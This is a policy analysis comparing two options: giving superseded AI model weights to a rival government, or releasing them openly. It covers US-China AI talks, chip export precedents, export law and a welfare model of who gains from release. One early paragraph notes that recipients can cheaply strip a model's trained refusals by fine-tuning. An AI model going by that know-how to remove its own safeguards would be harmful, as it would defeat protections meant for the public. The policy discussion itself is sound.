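# Giving older AI models to a rival government or releasing them to everyone

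## What are the two policies, and who has proposed them?

Countries that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) accumulate models that their developers have already surpassed. A leading country can keep these older models to itself or share them in two ways. It can give a model to the government of one rival country, most likely in exchange for something. Or it can publish the model, or let the company that built it do so, for anyone in the world to download. People who favour the first policy usually have in mind a bargain between the United States and China. People who favour the second mostly think of businesses, researchers and private users, and many of them never mention rival governments.

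### The terms

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run, copy and change the model. According to Scientific American, American laboratories generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, so people can use GPT or Claude through an app without having a copy. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can monitor how people use it and close their accounts.

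In an open-weight release, the developer instead posts the weights publicly. The term is narrower than "open source", which in science and software implies that the code and methods are public too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases advertised as open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The missing parts matter less to a government deciding what to hand over than to a scientist, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and adapt it to new purposes.

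Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that it declines certain requests. Others, such as a second program that screens answers before the user sees them, run on the provider's servers and are not transferred with the weights. A recipient of the weights can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data, which Özcan and colleagues describe as cheap and easy. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident.

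Hosted access can also transfer some of a model's capability, because a recipient who collects enough of its answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed, defends distillation as a normal way to improve models and distinguishes it from unlawful extraction from closed ones. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues in *2028 AI leadership* that American policymakers should disrupt Chinese laboratories' distillation of American models. How much capability spreads this way is disputed. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

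### What "one generation old" means

Suppose a laboratory in the leading country finishes the world's best AI model in December 2026, replacing its model from March. Under a targeted transfer, the leading country gives the March model only to the rival's government, perhaps in return for a promise to stop some dangerous line of research. Under an open-weight release, it posts the March model's weights on a public site such as Hugging Face. The rival's government can download them the same day, and so can its companies, the leading country's allies, a university in a third country and any criminal group with the hardware to run them. In both cases, the leading country keeps the December model to itself.

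The March model is plainly one generation old. Real cases are harder to classify, because a generation can mean a version number, a number of months or a gap in ability. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Grok 4 had launched that July, according to Open Source For You's *Elon Musk and xAI open source Grok 2.5* (2025), and Grok 3 had come out in between, so the released model was two versions behind. Musk nonetheless described it as the company's best model of the previous year, according to Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. He also promised to open-source Grok 3 about six months later. When he confirmed this in February 2026, Grok 3 was a year old, by the dates in TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

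A model's age in months does not neatly measure its ability either. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. So a nine-month-old model may be nearly current at one kind of work and far behind at another.

Here, a model is one generation old if its developer's best model directly replaced it, whatever its version number. The delay in months is a separate measure, and it needs to be compared with how far the rival trails the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. Chan told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony in April 2026 that China's top models trail American ones by several months or more. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of one proposed US-China deal, puts the American lead at perhaps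 eight months. If that figure is right and still holds in December, a nine-month-old model may give the rival's government little that its own laboratories have not already built, at least in general ability. The same model could still greatly help a country or group with no laboratory of its own.

### Who receives the model, and in what form

Arguments about sharing often conflate who receives a model (a single government or the whole public) with how they receive it (hosted access or weights). Combining these choices gives four arrangements, shown here for the March model.

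| | Hosted access | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| **One government** | The rival's officials use the model on the leader's servers. The leader can watch, limit and cut off their use. | The rival's government gets its own copy. It can run, alter and pass on the model, and the leader cannot take it back. |
| **Everyone** | The public uses the model through an app or a paid service. The provider can monitor use and close accounts. | Anyone can download the model and alter it. Nobody can recall it. |

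A targeted transfer can take either form in the upper row. An open-weight release occupies only the lower right-hand cell. The lower left-hand cell covers selling or giving away access, which is how the public uses most American models now.

Distinguishing between giving away a model's weights and offering hosted access to it clears up some arguments. The objection that a gift to a rival is irreversible applies only to weights. The argument that the leader could monitor a rival's every request supports only hosted access. A free chatbot may reach as many people as an open-weight release, but its provider can switch it off overnight.

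### Proposals for lagged sharing

The most direct proposal for sharing older models between states is *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about what the US government might offer other countries in return for agreements on AI. It lists nine "levers" that let a government share AI technology while keeping an edge. One lever is the model's generation, so the United States could offer models "1-3 generations behind" its best. If American frontier work became secretive, michel adds, even those might be better than anything the public could otherwise use.

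Several of the other levers apply to the March model. The leader could share a narrow model, built for healthcare or supply chains, instead of a general one, because a narrow model is easier to evaluate. It could train the model to refuse dangerous questions and filter the answers of a hosted version. It could monitor use in real time, audit it occasionally, or do little monitoring. It could provide access through its servers without sharing the weights, so that it could end access at any time. It could also cap the model's speed or the number of copies running in parallel, which would limit how much a recipient could do with it, even on tasks the model can perform.

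Most of these controls, including monitoring, output filters, speed caps and revocation, work only if the model stays on the leader's machines. A government that hands over weights can still choose which generation to give and whether the model is narrow or general. It can also train the model to refuse some requests, though the recipient may then undo that training. The model's age therefore matters far more when weights are handed over than when the model is hosted, since it is one of the few limits a recipient cannot remove.

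For competitors, michel suggests sharing narrow models that favour defence over attack, in exchange for credible commitments to halt certain high-risk development and not to steal American weights. The post does not recommend giving China an older general-purpose model. It also separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing, by which michel means concessions that change the balance of power between giver and receiver. Sharing a frontier model's weights counts as power-sharing, while sharing its predecessor's weights falls somewhere between the two. This is a difficulty for the policy because michel also thinks a rival may demand real power in return for giving up its own advanced programme, and a model old enough to share safely may not provide enough.

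Proposals for open release differ mainly in what ends the delay. Musk's practice has been to release a model once a newer one is established. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) would legally require laboratories to publish small versions of their large models after a set lag. This is meant to ease security worries while outside researchers study the small models for safety. *Thoughts on open source AI* would let a developer publish a model after the developer has worked out and disclosed what threats it would enable and society has then put protections in place. It asks whether releasing GPT-5's weights would really be a catastrophe in 2100. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a formal welfare model to compare immediate release, permanent control, and a delayed release that gives defenders access first.

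### Why open older models to everyone?

Most arguments for opening older models are arguments for opening any model. Microsoft and its fellow signatories say that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, preserve competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and give cyber-defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough* adds that closed research leaves the next generation of scientists with only what a few companies choose to disclose, and argues that open weights without data and code only partly solve this problem.

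Two reasons for releasing models to everyone apply specifically to superseded ones. The first is that users who build work around a model have to rebuild on its successor when the company retires it, and then lose the successor too. The petition *Join the Movement to Open Sourcing Older AI Models* asks companies to publish such models and leave users in control of them. The second reason is preservation, because a model that ran only on its maker's servers disappears when the maker retires it. Vale.Rocks' *AI model history is being lost* complains that little of the technology's development will survive for anyone to examine.

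Open release also involves national rivalry, in the form of a contest for users. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring further adoption. Jiang presents xAI's release of Grok 2.5 as an American entry in the same contest. A government that released an old model to everyone on these grounds would be trying to win customers and developers away from its rival, not giving the rival something in return for a promise.

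### Why share with a rival?

Writing on "benefit sharing", the effort to spread the gains from AI across borders, is mostly about poorer countries. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, start from the possibility that current AI development may leave out billions of people. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists geopolitical advantage as a motive, along with economic development and technological self-determination. The case for including a rival rests on the geopolitical motive.

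michel's version is that a state which can enjoy the security and economic benefits of advanced AI has less reason to race for the technology, so the leader gains time for safety work. A second argument, from *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, treats sharing as insurance. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will come out on top, each should prefer a promise to share some of the winnings over an outright gamble, and the opportunity closes once the winner is clear. Stafford and Trager's formal model of sharing between competitors and a proposal for a joint laboratory belong to the same family.

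Another plan would share AI research but keep model weights secret. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary. Its supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would publish nearly all AI research for everyone, including China, while guarding weights even against states. The reasoning is that a company gains little by racing to find improvements in secret once every laboratory can see them all, whereas leaked weights would speed up covert projects and increase misuse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the concessions that would attract Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. This objection applies equally to model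 transfers.

Anthropic argues for the opposite course, tightening controls on advanced computing and lengthening the American lead. Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI benefit sharing* raises a different concern, that "sharing" may make recipients dependent on the giver. This concern applies most to hosted access, because the giver can cut it off.

For the same March model, a targeted transfer and an open-weight release differ in five ways: (1) who ends up with the model, including people the leader never meant to have it; (2) what conditions the leader can attach to its use; (3) whether the leader can withdraw access after a broken promise; (4) how the leader, the rival and everyone else gain or lose relative to one another; and (5) what the leader can get in return, since the public, unlike a government, cannot sign an agreement.

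## What have governments actually done?

No government is publicly known to have given a rival state the weights of a frontier AI model, whether current or superseded. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that US president Donald Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. The nearest precedents are American sales of older chips to China, talks among allies about early access to new models, and the publication of weights by private companies.

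### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China already negotiate over AI, so a model transfer would at least have a forum. They held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. At a Washington summit that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said the next meeting would take place by November.

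The incident channel is a kind of hotline. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a notice. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they notify each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreed text defines an incident, and suggests one possible example in which model weights are involved, the theft of a model by one country from the other.

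Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. In his published remarks, Xi said more generally that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

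The two sides then set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three topics: a shared way of classifying AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and including AI governance in wider exchanges that would give China and other countries a full say. Neither Bessent's remark nor the commentary's list includes access to models. Exchanging test methods would share some technical knowledge, but it would not give either country a capability it lacked.

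A transfer would need a much larger bargain than this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that a grand bargain or an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the two countries may not be able to agree on much more than the modest results of the September summit, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief would also make China less willing to accept restraints in exchange for an older American model. Neither government has publicly proposed such a trade, so the talks so far do not show whether China would accept one.

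### Selling superseded chips

The closest thing to a lagged transfer between the two rivals involves hardware. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that most AI developers use to train and run their models. It announced the H200 in November 2023 and its successor, Blackwell, in March 2024. On 8 December 2025, about a year after Blackwell chips began shipping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 was then one generation old in the sense used here. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about two and a half times as many calculations per second as the H200 at the precision commonly used in training.

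The sales came with conditions. Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials would consider licences case by case instead of presuming refusal, as they had before. Nvidia had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short, and it could send China no more than half the volume it sold at home. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to promise not to put them to military use. The US government also took a 25 per cent share, collected as a tariff. These terms applied to Nvidia and its customers, and Beijing did not have to make any commitments about its own AI programme.

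In July 2026, officials described exports of the licensed chips to China as "minimal". Beijing had restricted imports of the H200, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He is not a neutral judge of that gap, but his explanation fits Beijing's import restrictions, since every H200 that a Chinese company buys takes a sale from a domestic chipmaker.

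Trump has since described something close to a general policy of selling China chips that newer ones have replaced. In The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, he calls the chips sold so far "sort of semi-obsolete" and says that in two or three years he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell too, "because they'll have something else". He also predicts that Blackwell will be obsolete in another year, so he would allow the sale only after he expects the chip to be outdated. He made these remarks in an interview, and they commit nobody. His term ends in January 2029, and part of the period he mentions could fall after it.

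Congress may write a delay into law instead. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have brought their AI Overwatch Act into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill. According to The Straits Times, the act's supporters want to keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. A president would find it harder to trade away a statutory delay, which would make the policy more predictable but less useful in bargaining.

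The United States has also tightened control over the advanced chips it does not sell to China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from these chips in data centres outside China. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

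Rented computing resembles hosted access to a model, because the hardware stays outside the user's country and the owner can end the contract. Washington still treated it as a gap to close, perhaps partly because the owner is often a company in a third country that wants to keep its customers and has little interest in monitoring them for the American government. The new rule shows that the ability to end access later was not enough to reassure officials in this case. It does not show that they would reject every kind of hosted access, since a model running on servers supervised by the American government would be easier to control.

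Beijing's response was mild. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need for products from chips to military equipment. A ministry researcher, Zhou Mi, said China was being patient and still had "many options". A country that withdraws technology from a rival can therefore expect retaliation in another area, even if not immediately.

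The chip sales are good evidence that an American administration will let a rival have superseded technology. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Trump left open sales of older-generation chips only, and accepted that China will develop its own if the United States refuses to supply them. The same argument could be made for AI models, since the leader gives up little by sharing what the rival will soon build anyway.

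Chips are an imperfect comparison for model weights because a seller can limit the quantity of chips a buyer gets. The seller can count shipments, the buyer needs thousands of chips for a large training run, and each chip eventually wears out. A cap of half the American sales volume therefore limits how much computing power China gains from H200s. No similar cap could apply to weights after the first delivery, because a single copy can be duplicated onto any number of machines at almost no cost.

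Beijing's reluctance to buy foreign chips also may not predict how it would respond to being given a model. It has a reason to refuse the chips, because relying on them leaves its companies exposed to further American restrictions. Model weights need no resupply once China has them. Chinese laboratories could study an American model in private while the government still told companies to build products on domestic ones. Beijing might therefore accept a model after turning down chips, though it would have to weigh the possibility that the Americans had hidden something harmful in it.

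### Early access for friends

Governments have been more willing to discuss sharing new models with allies. In June 2026 the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies that includes the United States but not China, discussed "trusted partner" access, which lets selected governments and companies use advanced models that are closed to others. The United States has an especially large role in deciding who gets new models because American companies build most of the leading ones.

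This is targeted sharing, but of a new model with allies rather than an old model with a rival. An ally wants early access partly so that its banks, hospitals and power companies can find weaknesses in their software before attackers use a similar model against them. That benefit shrinks as the model ages, so a superseded model would be a poor substitute.

Trusted-partner access shows that a government can help choose who uses a privately owned model, which is one precedent for a deal with a rival. But it gives little evidence about whether the resulting controls would hold against an adversary. An ally that breaks the rules risks a valuable relationship, and it has less reason to probe the system for secrets. A rival government would probably try to use its access to gather intelligence and distil the model.

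### How export law treats weights

The law has been more specific about rivals than diplomacy has. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework limited chip exports worldwide and imposed the first US export control specifically on model weights. The control covered closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion, calculations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could receive these weights under a license exception. BIS would by default refuse a license to send them to China.

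The control did not apply to published weights, for two reasons. American export regulations generally do not cover technology that its owner has made available to the public without restriction, which includes weights posted on an open website. BIS also concluded that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks.

If the March model from the earlier example had taken more than 10^26 calculations to train, its developer would have needed a licence under the framework to send the weights to a Chinese ministry, and would almost certainly have been refused one. But the developer could have posted the weights online without a licence, and the ministry could have downloaded them the same day.

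A regulator might worry more about secret deals than about open releases for several reasons. A company that publishes its weights can no longer sell exclusive access to them, so few companies would do it merely to help one foreign customer. A private sale to Beijing could be lucrative and go unnoticed. Publication also lets American researchers and defenders examine the same model that the rival has. But none of this makes the published model less useful to the rival.

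Under the framework's second exemption, BIS did not control closed weights that were less powerful than the best open model, however much computing had gone into training them. The reasoning was that withholding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. The exemption set no minimum age, so once another developer published a stronger model, an older one could have left the controlled category without any decision to release it.

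None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Its stated objections were the burden on American companies and the offence to dozens of countries placed in a second tier. The treatment of model weights was not the main complaint.

The decision left weights under the general export regulations, which can still require a licence if an exporter knows that a recipient will use American technology for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, or if the recipient is on the government's list of restricted organisations. Giving unpublished weights to a body connected with the Chinese military would probably meet one of these tests. A sale to an ordinary Chinese company would be harder to stop on these grounds alone. The November 2026 rule on remote access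 covers chips and servers, so it does not restore the lost control on weights.

Export law is also a limited guide to the policy because it governs what companies may send abroad, whereas a targeted transfer would be a decision by the state. A US government that wanted to give Beijing the March model could license the transfer, but it would still have to buy the weights from the private company that owns them, persuade the company to hand them over, or try to compel it. An open release needs only the company's decision. This difference helps explain why there are many open releases to study and no known transfer to a rival.

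### Open release from the other side

In the best-known recent example of a release that reached a rival, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. American companies and the American government could download them on the same terms as everyone else. The release fits the contest for users described earlier. Nothing suggests that Moonshot meant to do the American government a favour, and the government gave nothing in return.

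Kimi K3 is a weak precedent for the leader's choice because most estimates put China behind the United States, and a follower that publishes a model gives its rival less than a leader would. Its release still matters to the leader because it changes what a rival or anyone else can already get. Under the exemption in the Diffusion Framework, a strong Chinese release could have freed some older American closed models from export controls. The framework is no longer in effect, but the same reasoning applies to marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing substitutes already allow.

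In August 2026 the US government decided to exempt Chinese open-weight models from its tests. Testing before release gives a government leverage over a developer that needs its goodwill, and Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, does not. Once Kimi K3 was published, it could not have been recalled after a bad test result, but the result could have warned American users about what the model could do. The exemption is hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If such models are dangerous enough to justify a race, there is a case for measuring what they can do.

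Beijing is also considering tiered rules that would sort models by sensitivity and keep the most sensitive ones in China. A lag is based on a model's age, but under these rules age would matter only so far as it affected sensitivity. An old model that was unusually good at finding software flaws could stay in China while a newer, more harmless one went abroad. The effect would depend largely on where officials drew the lines and whether they applied them to companies that depend on foreign users.

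If tiered rules kept China's strongest models from being released, the United States would face less pressure to release older models to compete for users. An American release would also add more risk than it does now, because criminals and foreign governments would have fewer good substitutes to download. A policy of openly releasing each model after a fixed delay would not account for either change unless someone checked, at the time of release, what else was available.

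## Who ends up with the model under each policy?

An open release gives everyone the same file on the same day, but some gain far more from it than others. A government that was about to build an equally good AI model gains very little, while a criminal group with no other way to get one gains nearly everything the model can do. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* builds a formal framework around this difference, with arithmetic simple enough to extend to a transfer to one government.

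### What an open release adds for each group

Commey sorts the people who might use a dangerous model into three groups. The first is sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors. When a developer keeps its model private, they can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a comparable foreign release. A rival government belongs in this group. Opportunistic adversaries have little money or skill and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that could use the model to protect their systems.

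If the developer withholds the model, each group gets an adequate substitute after a random wait. Commey draws the wait from an exponential distribution, so a group's chance of getting a substitute in the next month stays the same however long it has already waited. If the rate is λ, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group has a substitute by time t is 1 − exp(−λt).

If the developer publishes the weights instead, that chance rises by exp(−λt), to 1. If the model is worth q units of capability to a group, release adds q·exp(−λt) to the group's expected capability at time t. The table gives this increase one year after release, using Commey's baseline rates for the first two groups.

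| Group | Rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0 | Nearly q |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries because they would otherwise have waited longer. This is the best argument for release in the framework, since withholding a model to buy time for defenders may hold them back more than it holds back the adversaries. But the argument depends on the adversaries being faster. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, and release adds 0.82 units to the adversaries and only 0.22 to the defenders.

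The value of q can also differ between groups. In Commey's baseline, the model is worth 1.10 units to a sophisticated adversary and 0.95 to a defender. Over a year, release still adds slightly more for the defender (0.47) than for the adversary (0.43). Over horizons shorter than about seven months, the adversary gains more, because the defender's slower access to substitutes has not yet had much effect.

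The opportunists gain about twice as much as the defenders, so the case for release has to account for them as well as for sophisticated adversaries. Release may still be a good idea, because the same capability may do little harm when unskilled people have it and a lot of good when maintainers do.

The same formula gives a first estimate of what a delay achieves. Suppose each group's wait for a substitute begins when the leader finishes its March model, and the leader publishes the weights in December. At the baseline rates, sophisticated adversaries have a 51 per cent chance of having a substitute by then, and defenders have a 41 per cent chance. The delay therefore about halves what release gives to the adversaries. Release gives opportunists as much in December as it would have in March, because they still have no other way to get a comparable model.

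Opportunists sometimes have another route to a model, because other developers also publish theirs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared open models with earlier closed ones on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on short exercises as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That puts the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones.

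If that lag held for every kind of task, anyone could download an open equivalent of the March model by October. Publishing the March model in December would then add little for any of the three groups. Commey's framework cannot represent this well because it assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, whereas a foreign release gives all of them a substitute on the same day.

The lag may not hold, though. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed ones made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the American government's testing centre, found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models. Beijing's planned tiered rules could also push the opportunists' rate back towards zero.

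### What the four-policy simulations found

Commey then compares four things a developer could do with a dangerous model:

- keep it behind hosted or gated access;
- give it to selected defenders and publish it later;
- publish it at once with default safeguards;
- publish it at once with almost no restrictions.

For each policy, the calculation adds up the benefits of wider use over time and subtracts the harm. Harm grows more than proportionally with the adversaries' capability lead over the defenders. Publishing weights also incurs a one-time penalty because it can't be undone.

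With the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards. It scores −1.07 on Commey's normalised welfare scale, slightly better than publishing with safeguards immediately (−1.11). Keeping control scores −1.46, and publishing with minimal restrictions scores −1.96. Commey capped the head start at two years and warns against reading 1.72 as a recommendation because it is so close to the cap.

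Commey varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations to see how much the ranking depends on them. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, the head start in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. The level of opportunistic misuse mattered more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Permanent control came out best only 2.5 per cent of the time in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, but 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. It came out best 25.3 per cent of the time when sophisticated adversaries were slowest and 12.9 per cent when they were fastest.

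These percentages are shares of input combinations, not probabilities that a policy is right. They depend on which combinations Commey allowed. With wider ranges for all thirteen inputs, control won in 32.3 per cent of combinations and safeguarded release in 33.4 per cent.

The framework assumes that the developer sticks to the policy it announces, that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, and that a substitute is either fully adequate or useless. It therefore cannot represent a model that is good at finding software flaws but bad at exploiting them. The baseline also assumes that everyone who downloads the weights can use them the same day. Someone must put a number on an irreversible catastrophe before doing the calculation.

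Commey calls the rates illustrative. They are not calibrated to data, so the figures of 0.39q and 0.50q are worked examples. Commey also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute and how many attackers only a public release would enable. The result more likely to hold up is that anyone who wants to withhold a model should be able to say whom that would delay and by how long.

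### Giving the model to one government

Commey does not model a targeted transfer. The extension here is inferred from Commey's formula, and its leak rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

The rival gets the model immediately whether the weights are transferred to it or released openly. Its expected gain is q·exp(−λt) in both cases, so the two policies are almost equivalent for the rival's own use and differ mainly in how they affect everyone else.

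Defenders outside the rival country gain nothing from the transfer, although many could use the March model, or a better one, through hosted access. Criminal and terrorist groups get the weights only if a copy escapes. An official or engineer in the rival country could leak or sell one, hackers working for a third state or a gang could steal one, or the rival government could publish the weights or pass them to an ally. If each of these happens at a constant rate, independent of the others, the rates add up to a single leak rate.

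| Time since transfer | Chance of a leak at 0.1 a year | Chance of a leak at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 39% |
| Two years | 18% | 63% |
| Three years | 26% | 78% |

The lower rate means one escape every ten years on average, and the higher rate one every two years. Even at the higher rate, the transfer delays access considerably. On average, outsiders would have the weights for 48 per cent of the three years at the higher rate and 14 per cent at the lower rate, compared with the whole period under an open release. These figures also apply only if every escape is public. If a spy agency steals the weights and keeps them secret, one more state has them, but opportunists still don't.

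The leader's own copy could also leak, whether or not it makes a transfer. If that copy leaks at a rate of 0.1 a year and the rival's copy adds another 0.1, the chance of a leak within three years rises from 26 to 45 per cent, so the transfer adds 19 percentage points.

Nobody knows what the real leak rate would be, because no government has made such a transfer. It would depend heavily on how the rival used the model. A ministry that kept the weights on a few isolated machines could probably guard them well. If the rival wanted its hospitals, universities and software companies to benefit, it would have to give many more people access, either to the weights or to services that others could distil. A model shared widely for economic benefit would therefore probably leak more easily than one that stays inside a security agency, though the agency may be the recipient the leader trusts least.

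Whether the rival would publish the model is the hardest part to estimate. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives several reasons why Beijing has let Chinese companies publish their weights. Open models win users abroad, help start-ups attract investment and talent, and undercut expensive American services. Publishing an American model would bring China little prestige and help its start-ups less than publishing their own, but it would still hurt American companies that charge for access to similar models.

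However, publishing the model would also give it to China's other adversaries and to criminals who attack Chinese targets. Webster expects officials to stop open releases when the security risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the benefits. Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduce the hacking ability of new models before releasing them, and that Alibaba withholds the weights of its latest flagship. A government that encourages this for domestic models would probably guard a foreign one that is good at hacking.

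Assuming a constant rate hides some of the risk. The chance that a rival publishes the weights could be very low while the bargain holds, then jump during a dispute over trade or Taiwan, when publication would be an easy way to retaliate. Accidental leaks may also become more likely as the model ages, since people guard outdated models less carefully, though the model would be worth less to a thief by then.

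### Who can actually run the weights

Under Commey's baseline, everyone gets the model on the day of release, but not everyone who has the file can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI, for its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A state or a large criminal organisation can easily pay that, but a lone extremist or a small hospital that wants to check its own software cannot.

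The hardware barrier therefore hinders both opportunists and the poorest defenders. Commey tests a version of this by adding a delay between the release of the weights and their effective use. When this delay is added to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beats a head start for selected defenders only if defenders as a whole get the published model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. With very large models, these adversaries may well be quicker, since many of them already have the hardware.

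Many companies run open models on their own hardware and rent out access, so a customer needs only an account and a payment method. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Based on advertised prices, which may differ from actual costs, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost about $85 on Claude Opus, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host can monitor its customers and close their accounts, but the developer cannot make it do so, and a banned customer can move to another host.

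Smaller models avoid the hardware problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss, published in 2025, comes in a version that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models now run on a personal device. Distillation can turn a large model into a small one. DeepSeek published six smaller distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025, so people who could not run R1 had a smaller model to use the same day. Once weights are public, one well-equipped group can distill the model for everyone else, though the small copy will usually be weaker.

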